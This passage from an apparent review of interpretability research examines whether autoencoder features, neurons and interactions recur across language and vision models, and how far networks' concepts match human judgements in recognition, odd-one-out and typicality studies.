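| Type of autoencoder | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Similarity also above 0.7 in both |
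|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The figures for "same partner" are high, but a feature and its partner can have different meanings. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data feature responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Reconstruction was often close to the reference at these budgets, so two autoencoders can reconstruct almost equally well with mostly different features.

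Even these figures may overestimate how much two independent runs share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders. With thousands of features, that would almost never happen by chance, so the two runs probably began from the same random values. If so, a feature that stayed near its starting direction in both runs would match because of that shared start. Paulo and Belrose similarly report that the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection, all began from one seed, which may have inflated the matches previously found between its layers.

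Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features from small and large samples converge as the amount of data grows, if only one set of features fits the training objective best and training finds it. The experiments with different seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Neurons avoid the problem of unstable extraction because they are part of the network itself. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in separately trained models. They began with models that differ only in their random seed, assuming this was the smallest possible change. Models that differ in more ways should agree no more than these do.

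*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found neurons that recurred across them. These universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. They also matter for prediction, since switching them off significantly increased the model's loss. Those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

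But a high correlation only shows that two neurons respond to the same text. Later layers could still use them differently. For example, one network might use its French neuron to predict French words, while the other uses its own to suppress English words. To compare the neurons' roles, researchers would have to switch off each one and check whether the two networks' predictions change in the same way.

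Separately trained networks can't be expected to agree completely, because even their predictions differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again in all but the smaller models, and they did so faster in larger models. Agreement was better for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". Features that respond to rare words may therefore differ between networks because the networks learned different things, in addition to any instability in the autoencoders.

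### Carrying features over with a learned map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, compared smaller and larger models from the same family. For each pair, they trained one map from the small model's activations to the large model's and another in the opposite direction. Both maps were affine, meaning they multiply by a matrix and then add a constant vector. The researchers then ran the lower layers of one model, mapped the activations and fed them into the upper layers of the other model, which produced the prediction. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

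| Pair of models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and say that the smaller model limits their performance. That fits GPT-2 best, where feeding the small model into the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's loss. For Gemma, feeding the small model into the large one gives a loss of 3.28, well above that of either model. This is 0.92 more than the large model's loss, so the stitched model gives the correct next token about 60% less probability than the large model does, on (geometric) average.

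An autoencoder can be carried across in the same way. If $D$ is the matrix that maps the large model's activations down to the small model's and $U$ is the one that maps them up, the new encoder and decoder matrices are

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,D, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = U\,W_{\text{dec}}$$

with matching changes to the constant terms. Without further training, the transferred Gemma autoencoders left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that they can only use as many dimensions as the small model has.

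Transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, starting from one took 30% to 50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance. Its features also moved less during training than features that began in random directions, which suggests that the map put them near useful directions. But the seed experiments show that many sets of features can work about equally well. Training may settle near wherever it begins, and an autoencoder trained on the large model from a random start might have found different features.

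Chen and colleagues found that structural features transferred more consistently than semantic ones, which tended to transfer either very well or badly. To tell the two apart, they had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure and changing the content. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, like one that responds to the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise. Steering directions for languages also transferred unevenly. They could make Gemma respond in some languages but had little effect for others.

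Individual features can also change their role. One GPT-2 feature that turned down an attention head still did so after transfer to the medium model, but there it also turned up another head.

A map gives every direction in the small model a counterpart in the large one, whether or not the large model uses that counterpart. To show that a feature is shared, researchers therefore need tests like this one, in which they change the transferred feature and measure its effect.

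### Feature lists built to be shared

Two groups have gone further and fitted one list of features to several models. In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues published SharedSAE, a single autoencoder for small Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the list of features.

The list of features is shared by design. During training, either the models select the active features together or one randomly chosen model selects them for all, and each model's feature activations must help to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

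The shared list explained 80.3% of the variance on average, slightly less than the 83% explained by the four separate autoencoders. Feature activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as they did with separate autoencoders whose features the researchers paired afterwards. Ognev and colleagues point out that some of their measures may reflect the training pressure. For instance, features that the models select jointly are active together by construction.

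SPARC, an earlier method for shared lists, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when models selected features jointly, but lower ones when each model had to select features alone. Selecting alone is the fairer test, although the encoders were still trained jointly.

Ognev and colleagues found that sharing one list of features across models reduced accuracy only slightly. Feature activations from Qwen3 explained about 74% of the variance in Llama-3.2, compared with 78.5% for Llama-3.2's own. The two models must therefore represent much of the same information about a text. Some of that information may just be which words the text contains, since even untrained networks preserve that. Training a shared list on untrained versions of the four models would show how much of the agreement comes from this alone. The group claims only that a shared list can be learned for the models it tested.

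In August 2026, Kim, Mun and Han (*One Adapter Pair per Model*) trained adapters that convert the activations of four language models into one common space and back. The training loss was lower when the adapters placed different models' activations for the same text close together. After training the adapters, they trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on the common space. They later added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training its adapter to match each text's average position across the other four models.

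For each text, they compared the 32 features active for one model with the 32 active for another. They calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number of distinct features in either. It averaged between 0.591 and 0.614 for pairs of the original models, or about 24 shared features out of 32. Pairs with OLMo scored about as high, although the autoencoder had never been trained on it. But OLMo's adapter had learned to put each text where the other models put it, so the autoencoder should give similar features.

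Kim and colleagues report that random sets of features overlap by about 0.001. This baseline treats all features as equally common, but in practice a few frequent features could appear in many sets. Comparing the models on different texts would give a more realistic baseline.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether individual features respond to the same texts in different models, by comparing the texts that activate each feature most. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.569, and the top tenth scored at least 0.778. The two features they show, for cardinal numbers and for nationalities, scored 0.85 and 0.82. They chose these from the high-overlap group before looking at the texts, and they say the examples are not a random sample.

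The choice of models also made agreement more likely. Before training, the group tested whether a linear map from each of nine candidate models to Llama-3.2-3B could identify the matching text among 4,096. They kept the four models that succeeded at least 98% of the time and rejected the other five, which succeeded less than 5% of the time. One rejected model was Gemma-3-4B, but a smaller Gemma-3 worked fairly well in SharedSAE, so a rejection may reflect the type of map more than a lack of shared features.

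Replacing a model's activations with the shared autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an autoencoder trained for that model alone.

### Do interactions transfer better than neurons?

Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) write that interactions transfer between inputs and between models, "whereas individual neurons do not exhibit similar transferability". They suggest that interactions may therefore be more fundamental. They tested whether interactions transfer but not whether neurons do, and they cite no experiment on neuron transfer to support this claim.

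Taken literally, the claim is too broad, because the GPT-2 studies found neurons that recur across training runs. The narrower claim that interactions are more likely than neurons to recur could still be true.

Even then, interactions wouldn't necessarily be more fundamental. Networks that give the same scores on masked inputs have the same AND interactions, whatever their neurons do. Training pushes networks with the same task towards the same scores, at least on normal inputs, but it doesn't push their individual neurons to match.

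None of these studies measures how well both features and interactions transfer between the same two models, and their published figures are not enough to compare the two kinds of transfer.

| Reported overlap | What it counts | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (Paulo and Belrose) | All features in an autoencoder | Two autoencoders on one network |
| 0.59–0.61 (Kim and colleagues) | The 32 features active on a text, after joint training | Different language models |
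| 42.7% (Zhang and colleagues) | Positive interactions, weighted by size | Two image networks trained on different photographs |

The 42% measures how stable a method is on one network, while the 42.7% compares two separately trained networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Two features almost never reach a similarity of 0.7 by chance, but two lists of interactions can overlap substantially by chance if both contain mostly small sets of parts. An autoencoder's features also cover a large sample of text, while a list of interactions describes one input.

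Extraction is unstable for interactions too, as the two searches on one BERT model showed. A fair comparison would therefore measure features and interactions on the same models and texts, repeat each extraction on a single model, and calculate for both

$$\frac{\text{overlap between models} - \text{overlap by chance}}{\text{overlap between repeats on one model} - \text{overlap by chance}}$$

Suppose 25% of features match between two models and 40% match between repeats on one model, with no matches expected by chance. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.63. Suppose also that 45% of interactions match between the models and 90% match between repeats, with 30% expected by chance. Subtracting the 30% from both figures before dividing gives 0.25. The features have transferred better, even though the interactions have the higher raw overlap.

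## Do people recognise what networks use?

Two networks could share every feature and interaction even if none of them made sense to a person. So the evidence on transfer can't settle the last part of Li and Zhang's claim, that the concepts partly match human ones.

In their abstract, Li and Zhang describe their result as "partially aligned with human intuition". They may mean that people would recognise the particular interactions a network uses. Or they may mean that the network relies on a few reusable patterns, which is how we imagine concepts work. That intuition is one of their reasons for testing sparsity. The second claim is weaker and needs no experiment, but it could be true even if nobody understood the network's patterns.

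They do make the stronger claim in the appendices, where they call the interactions they found in faces and sentences meaningful to humans. But they report no human participants, so this claim rests on their own reading of a few examples. In their conclusion, they repeat "sparse, transferable, and discriminative" but don't mention intuition.

### Reading the examples again

Li and Zhang gave two names to interactions among image patches, "two eyes" and "half face". "Two eyes" is fairly specific, because few sets of patches cover both eyes and little else, but "half face" is much looser and would fit many different sets.

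The sentences are easier to judge because Li and Zhang give the effects as numbers. For their sentiment network, they list these interactions in two sentences:

| "It's just not very smart" | Effect | "It is not too fast and not too slow" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very | −2.56 | not, too (first pair) | +6.49 |
| just, not | −1.52 | not, too (second pair) | +4.87 |
| just, very | +0.95 | too | −3.33 |
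| just, very, smart | +0.84 | not, slow | +1.59 |
| not, smart | −0.77 | and, not | −1.16 |

Most people would probably say the first sentence is negative because of "not" and "smart". That pair does lower the score, but it has the smallest effect of the five. "Not, very" has the largest, which also seems reasonable because "not very" often introduces a criticism. We would probably have accepted either pair as the strongest, so finding one of them at the top is weak evidence of a match.

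The positive effect of "just, very" is harder to explain. It comes from scores with all the other words masked, and people have no clear intuition about a review in which only "just" and "very" are visible.

Intuitively, we can predict the effect of negation more precisely. If "not" reverses the meaning of a word, the pair's effect should be about twice the size of the word's own effect, with the opposite sign. For example, if "too" lowers the score by 3 and "not too" should raise it by 3, the pair has to contribute +6, assuming "not" has no effect by itself. In the second example sentence, "too" has an effect of −3.33 and the first "not too" has an effect of +6.49, which is 1.95 times as large. For the second "not too", the ratio is only 1.46. This is the best sign of a human-like pattern in the examples, but it comes from one sentence, and the table doesn't show which "too" the −3.33 belongs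 to.

Li and Zhang also examined OPT-1.3B as it continued the sentence "Diabetes is a chronic condition that affects how the body uses and stores". For the next word "glucoses", they list "Diabetes" at +3.10, "body, stores" at +3.08 and "affects, and, stores" at +2.62. They describe the last group as relevant verbs, though only "affects" and "stores" are verbs.

The set "Diabetes, body, stores" seems the most relevant, yet its effect is −2.01. This probably corrects for double counting, as with "boring" and "disappointing", because "Diabetes" and "body, stores" both suggest glucose. The three effects add up to +4.17, a sensible total. But a reader who took the list as a set of concepts might conclude that the model treats these three words as evidence against glucose.

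In another example, OPT-1.3B continues "Physicist Isaac Newton was born in 1642 in the village of Newton" with "Abbot". Newton Abbot is a town in Devon, so it makes sense that "village, Newton" raises the score by 1.05. It is much harder to say why "1642, in, village, Newton" lowers it by 0.71.

A combination of parts can be unintuitive even when each part has a name. Li and Zhang, and later Ren and colleagues, found that some sets of motorbike parts usually count against the label "motorbike". People couldn't predict which sets from ordinary knowledge about motorbikes.

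The Shanghai group is more cautious about intuition in its later papers. In their 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues also hand-picked phrases they found meaningful to serve as input parts. Yet they propose "communicative learning", in which people would inspect and adjust a network's reasoning through its interactions. That would work only if people could understand the interactions, and the study doesn't test whether they can.

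### Sentences that people marked

A better test compares interactions with judgements that people made before anyone saw the explanation. The question-answering dataset HotpotQA allows this because its annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues checked whether the strongest interactions that SPEX found in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct involved those sentences.

Their measure takes the $r$ most important interactions and calculates what share of each one's sentences the annotators had marked:

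$$\text{Recovery@}r = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{|S^* \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

Here $S^*$ is the set of sentences the annotators marked, and $S_i$ is the set of sentences in the $i$-th most important interaction. Suppose the annotators marked sentences A and B, and the top four interactions are A alone, A with B, B with an irrelevant sentence, and an irrelevant sentence alone. These interactions score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so Recovery@4 is 0.625.

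Kang and colleagues used the top ten interactions and compared SPEX with two older methods, Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, both limited to sets of up to three sentences. SPEX had the highest recovery for every number of model runs they tried, and it needed few runs to come close to its best result. They plot the scores as curves and don't give the numbers in the text.

Scores on this measure need to be compared with chance. A set of sentences drawn at random would score $|S^*|/n$ on average, where $n$ is the number of sentences in the text. With three marked sentences, this is 25% for a text of 12 sentences but about 2% for a text of 128.

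The highest possible score is also below 1. Three marked sentences can form only seven sets, so at least three of the ten interactions must include an unmarked sentence. If no interaction has more than three sentences, the maximum is 0.90 with three marked sentences and 0.77 with two. A recovery of 0.6 would therefore be a much better result for a long text with two marked sentences than for a short text with three.

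A list can score highly even if the model doesn't combine the marked sentences. A, B and C each score 1 as single sentences, even if they have no joint effect. A list can also score fairly well if it leaves out one of the marked sentences. If it contains A, B, the pair A and B, and seven pairs that each join A to an irrelevant sentence, it scores 0.65 even though C is missing.

One of Kang and colleagues' examples is more direct. In a text of 128 sentences, the three sentences with the strongest three-way interaction were exactly the three that the annotators had marked. There are 341,376 possible sets of three, so this is very unlikely to be luck, even if Kang and colleagues chose this text from a hundred. The example can't show how often such exact matches occur. Counting them across all the questions would give a result that is easier to interpret than the recovery score.

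We would also expect this kind of agreement from any system that answers by reading the text. If one sentence names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, a person and a network each need both sentences to work out where the film's director was born. They agree because the question requires both sentences, and they could still represent directors and birthplaces in completely different ways.

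Disagreement is also ambiguous. The interactions explain the model's original answer even when it was wrong. A wrong answer may depend on the wrong sentences, so an accurate explanation of it would have low recovery. The model may also answer some questions from its training data rather than the text, since the texts come from Wikipedia. Reporting recovery separately for correct and incorrect answers, and excluding questions the model can answer without the text, would address most of these problems.

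### Legal cases and games of Go

In *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), the Shanghai group examined language models that predict legal judgments. It checked the models' interactions against human annotations of which phrases in a case should affect the judgment. Even when a model's answer appeared correct, a significant part of the interaction effects relied on phrases that shouldn't have mattered.

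This result is useful because it counts against alignment, and a search for pleasing examples would be unlikely to find it. But the annotators judged phrases, and nobody had to decide whether a combination of them amounted to a legal concept. A lenient rule for combinations would also let many through by chance. Suppose four of ten phrases are relevant, four irrelevant and two forbidden, and a pair passes if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. Then 22 of the 45 possible pairs (49%) pass, whatever the model has learned.

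The group's study of Go, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023), extracted interactions among stones from a network that estimates who is winning, in the hope that players could learn from them. Some of the patterns fitted what Go players already believed and others conflicted with it. A conflict could mean that the network has learned something players haven't, that it is wrong, or that the masked boards were too unnatural to give sensible scores. To tell these apart, researchers could teach some players the unfamiliar patterns and others random ones, then compare how well the two groups judge new positions.

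### Predicting what activates a unit

The most direct experiments on recognition concern units in image networks, not interactions. They borrow from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's perceptions depend on what they are shown. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the following task:

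1. Participants see reference images that activate a unit very strongly, and others that activate it very weakly.
2. They then see two new photographs, one of which activates the unit strongly.
3. They choose which one it is.

Participants don't have to name anything, and each question has a correct answer that the researchers know in advance. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the references were synthetic images, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 92% for ordinary photographs. If we assume participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it on 64% of the questions with synthetic images and 84% of those with photographs.

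So people can often pick up the pattern that a unit responds to, at least in Inception V1, the 2014 network tested. But the new photographs were also extreme cases, and telling a very strong activation from a very weak one is easier than predicting a moderate one. Participants could also succeed by matching colours or textures. For example, someone who noticed green fur-like patches in all the strong references could answer correctly without recognising any everyday concept.

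In a harder task, people judge which part of an image matters to the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different place covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Participants were right 60% of the time without any reference images, perhaps because it is usually a good guess that covering the main object will reduce the activation. Accuracy rose to 68% with synthetic references and to 66–67% with other kinds, such as ordinary photographs. Seeing what a unit responds to therefore only slightly improved people's predictions of how it would respond to a change.

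*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, using more than 130,000 responses from people. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict. Newer and larger networks classify images more accurately, but none of the newer ones had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, and some appeared to have units that were harder to predict.

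In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) then developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. They found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. This finding depends on the score working for networks that people never rated, although the researchers tested some of its predictions in a new experiment with participants.

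Units in better networks may be harder to recognise because these networks spread their concepts over many units, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, rather than because the concepts are less human-like. Repeating the prediction task with directions or autoencoder features instead of units would help to separate these explanations.

### Describing features in words

For language models, researchers usually ask whether someone can describe a unit or feature in words. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the paper's authors rated how interpretable autoencoder features and single neurons from a small language model were, without knowing which was which. The features scored much higher. Hiding the labels prevented deliberate favouritism, but with only one rater, we can't tell whether others would see the same patterns.

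Human ratings are slow, so most later studies use the automatic description test. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 to write and test the descriptions. Only about one in 300 neurons (more than 1,000 in total) had a description that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

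In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether neurons were active on all the text that fitted their descriptions, and only on that text. They also changed the neurons' activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the descriptions implied. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and changing those neurons' activations had little or none of the expected effect.

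A feature can also score badly because its description is poor, as people may notice a pattern at once but find it difficult to put into words. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses tasks that need no description. In one, a person or a language model sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. With five passages, chance is 20%. This task is closer to the experiments with images, and it allows a direct comparison between human and automatic judgements.

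Neither approach shows that a network learned the pattern, because people would probably also recognise the features tied to one word that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. Recognition tests therefore need the same control, with features from a random version of the network mixed in.

### How a name can seem to fit

When researchers choose which examples to show, even random patterns can look meaningful. Suppose people could find a plausible name for one in ten randomly chosen sets of image patches. A photograph with 40 salient interactions would then have about four that seem meaningful by chance, and 50 photographs would have about 200, while a figure needs only a handful. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing a random sample, or by asking people to rate every salient interaction on a few inputs.

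A name chosen after seeing the result may not describe what the network uses. Kang and colleagues gave a photograph of a dog with a basketball to a model that answers questions about images, and it replied "A dog playing with a basketball." The patches showing the dog and the ball had a positive joint effect on this answer. They suggest that the model understands that the dog is playing with the ball. But the model could instead have learned that captions with both a dog and a ball usually contain "playing". Testing it on a photograph of a dog asleep beside a ball would help distinguish these explanations. The joint effect should weaken if it depends on the activity and persist if it depends only on the two objects.

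Kang and colleagues used a trolley puzzle to test an explanation produced by SPEX. The puzzle's last sentence says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched", which ought to make the right answer, leaving the lever alone, even easier. But SPEX found that many words in that sentence pushed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards the wrong answer, which implied that removing the sentence would improve accuracy. When the researchers removed it, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. The model had responded to the sentence in the opposite way to a sensible reader.

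As with the labels in Network Dissection, a name can fit a feature's strongest activations but not most of the others. Suppose 10,000 words activate a feature, and 95% of the 1,000 that activate it most strongly are about dogs, but only 20% of the other 9,000 are. Anyone who looks only at the top examples will call it a dog feature, but only 27.5% of the words that activate it are about dogs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared an obvious pattern within one collection of text, but the pattern could be quite different in another.

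Test sets can hide errors in a feature's description if half of their passages activate the feature, because most features are rarely active in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of passages, and its description fits 90% of those and 5% of the rest. On a test set split evenly between active and inactive passages, the description would be right 92.5% of the time. In ordinary text, only about 3.5% of the passages it fits would activate the feature.

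None of the studies behind the 2023 claim includes a comparable experiment, but the image task could be adapted to interactions fairly easily. Participants would see a sentence, the network's answer and two pairs of words, one with a salient interaction and one with almost no joint effect. They would choose the pair they think affects the network's answer more, then say whether it raises or lowers the score. The two pairs should be equally far apart in the sentence, and their words should have similar individual effects. Otherwise, participants could do well just by picking the pair with the more important words.

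With 200 independent answers, guessing would be unlikely to produce a score above 57%. The question about direction should be scored separately, because people may correctly choose "Diabetes, body, stores" as important but wrongly expect it to raise the score for "glucoses".

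## Do networks organise concepts as people do?

People can recognise each of a network's features without knowing how the network organises them. They might correctly name one unit "dog" and another "wolf", even though the network represents dogs as more like sofas than like wolves because dogs and sofas both appear indoors. For decades, psychologists have studied how people organise concepts. They ask people which things belong together and how typical a member is of its category. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists also study which properties people use to compare things, such as being edible or being red.

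*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity can't be a simple distance, because people's judgements of it change with the context and with the order of comparison. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can match these judgements very well if the weight of each property depends on the context.

### Choosing the odd one out

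The largest comparisons between people and networks use a task in which every judgement has a context:

1. A participant sees photographs of three objects, such as a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine.
2. The participant chooses the one that is least like the other two. Choosing the fire engine means that the strawberry and the banana are the most similar pair.
3. Researchers repeat this with many other sets of three, called triplets.

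Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, using 1,854 objects from an image collection called THINGS. These objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, so the choices cover only 0.44% of them. To predict the rest, researchers describe each object by a short list of numbers, one for each *dimension*, and fit these numbers to the choices. If $w_{id}$ is the value of object $i$ on dimension $d$, the similarity of two objects and the chance that $k$ is the odd one out are

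$$s_{ij} = \sum_d w_{id}\,w_{jd}, \qquad P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

A made-up example with two dimensions shows how this works.

| Object | "Food" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Banana | 1.6 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.2 |

The similarity is 2.4 between the strawberry and the banana, 1.2 between the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 between the banana and the fire engine. The formula then gives a 72% chance that people choose the fire engine and a 22% chance that they choose the banana.

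Many sets of dimensions give the same similarities. For example, rotating the two axes by 45 degrees would leave every prediction unchanged, but each new dimension would mix "food" with "red". The usual methods therefore require every value to be zero or above. This rules out most such mixtures, including this one, which would give the banana a value of −1.13. These methods also push most values towards zero, so part of the sparsity comes from the method, as it does with sparse autoencoders.

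The best-known human list has 66 dimensions, such as "red", "round" and "animal-related" (*Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*). Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, report that the list predicts 64.1% of choices not used to fit it. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and the ceiling is about 67% because people often disagree about the same three objects. A different fitting method (*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, 2026) predicts choices about as well, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm.

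These dimensions summarise a pattern of choices, and very different networks could produce the same pattern. They are not interactions or features in the sense used so far.

### Vision networks rely more on appearance

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this method to VGG-16, an image classifier of the kind Li and Zhang tested. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so the researchers calculated its choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer. They measured the similarity of each pair of photographs by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding up the products. The photograph outside the most similar pair was the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects.

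The fitting gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, so one accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but the correlations fell steadily across the remaining pairs.

Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "green", mainly semantic, such as "food-related", or a mixture. They worked in the same laboratory but didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from a network. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones played a much larger part in VGG-16. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, whose training included text.

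The raters agreed on 82% of the dimensions, so the difference probably isn't due to one person's judgement. Mahner and colleagues also tried to predict each dimension from word vectors learned from text, which should work better for semantic dimensions. In the main text they say this check confirmed the visual bias. But in the supplement they report "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks" on this measure, so it's unclear how much the check supports their claim.

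Even dimensions with the same name differed in which objects scored high on them. The human "animal" dimension was consistently high for animals, including some that scored very low on the network's closest counterpart. The network's dimension was also high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. Naming a feature after its strongest examples can hide such mismatches, but here comparing the network's dimension with the human one reveals them.

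*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a vision network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* isolates the effect of the training objective by comparing networks with the same architecture, training images and random seeds. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned to predict a language model's representation of each scene. Those trained on the language model's representations matched people's similarity judgements better. Training on category labels only requires a network to distinguish dogs from fish, so it does little to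 place them near each other.

### Language models rely more on meaning

Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from each of two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names and definitions of the objects, and gave Gemini the photographs. They then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, to match the number in the human list.

Of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. These correlations are too high to be luck, because two unrelated dimensions measured on 1,854 objects would rarely correlate much above 0.1. But the match is loose, since a correlation of 0.4 means that one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Du and colleagues also count 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, using a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation.

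These two models differ from people in the opposite way from vision networks. People had dimensions for "white", "red", "black", "tubular" and "spherical" that neither model had. The models had narrower semantic dimensions, such as "vegetables", "headwear" and "livestock", where people used a broad one such as "food". In one triplet, people chose by colour ("red") and ChatGPT-3.5 chose by function ("protective").

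Some of this gap comes from the experiment. A dictionary definition of an apple doesn't reveal whether the apple in the photograph is red or green. When the language model received descriptions of the images themselves, its choices agreed more with people's. But Gemini received the photographs and still lacked dimensions for specific colours. Both models were also several generations old by 2026.

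Du and colleagues measured overall agreement by comparing how often people and models judged each pair among 48 objects to be similar. For two open models, they also measured similarity from the activations.

| Comparison | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choices and people's choices | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Model's activations and people's choices | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Model's activations and its own choices | 0.38 | 0.55 |

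The last row matters most because it shows that a model's choices can be a poor guide to how its activations are arranged. Qwen2-VL's activations came only from the part that processes images, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a correlation of 0.70 in choices doesn't show that the model's features are arranged in a human-like way.

Language models also differ from people in what they capture about words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words. They found that the models matched people on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory or movement-related ones.

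In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours or musical tones are. The answers correlated with human judgements and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that people's judgements of pitch form. This finding and the result above can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A model can learn the relations among colours from text, since many sentences describe orange as lying between red and yellow, but it won't necessarily use colour when it compares a strawberry with a fire engine.

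### Categories and typical members

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how well items fit everyday categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three of these studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the data with the activations of more than 40 language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

To test the categories, the researchers used the k-means algorithm to sort the items by each model's activations into as many groups as there were human categories. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models scored about 0.55 using the best layer. OLMo-7B learned the grouping during training, with its score rising from near zero early on to about 0.45 after 100,000 steps.

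However, a good match doesn't require a large network. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best scores of modern models. Much of the human grouping can therefore be learned from which words tend to appear together.

The models matched people less well on typicality. The researchers measured how close each model placed an item to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order. Most models scored below 0.2, and BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

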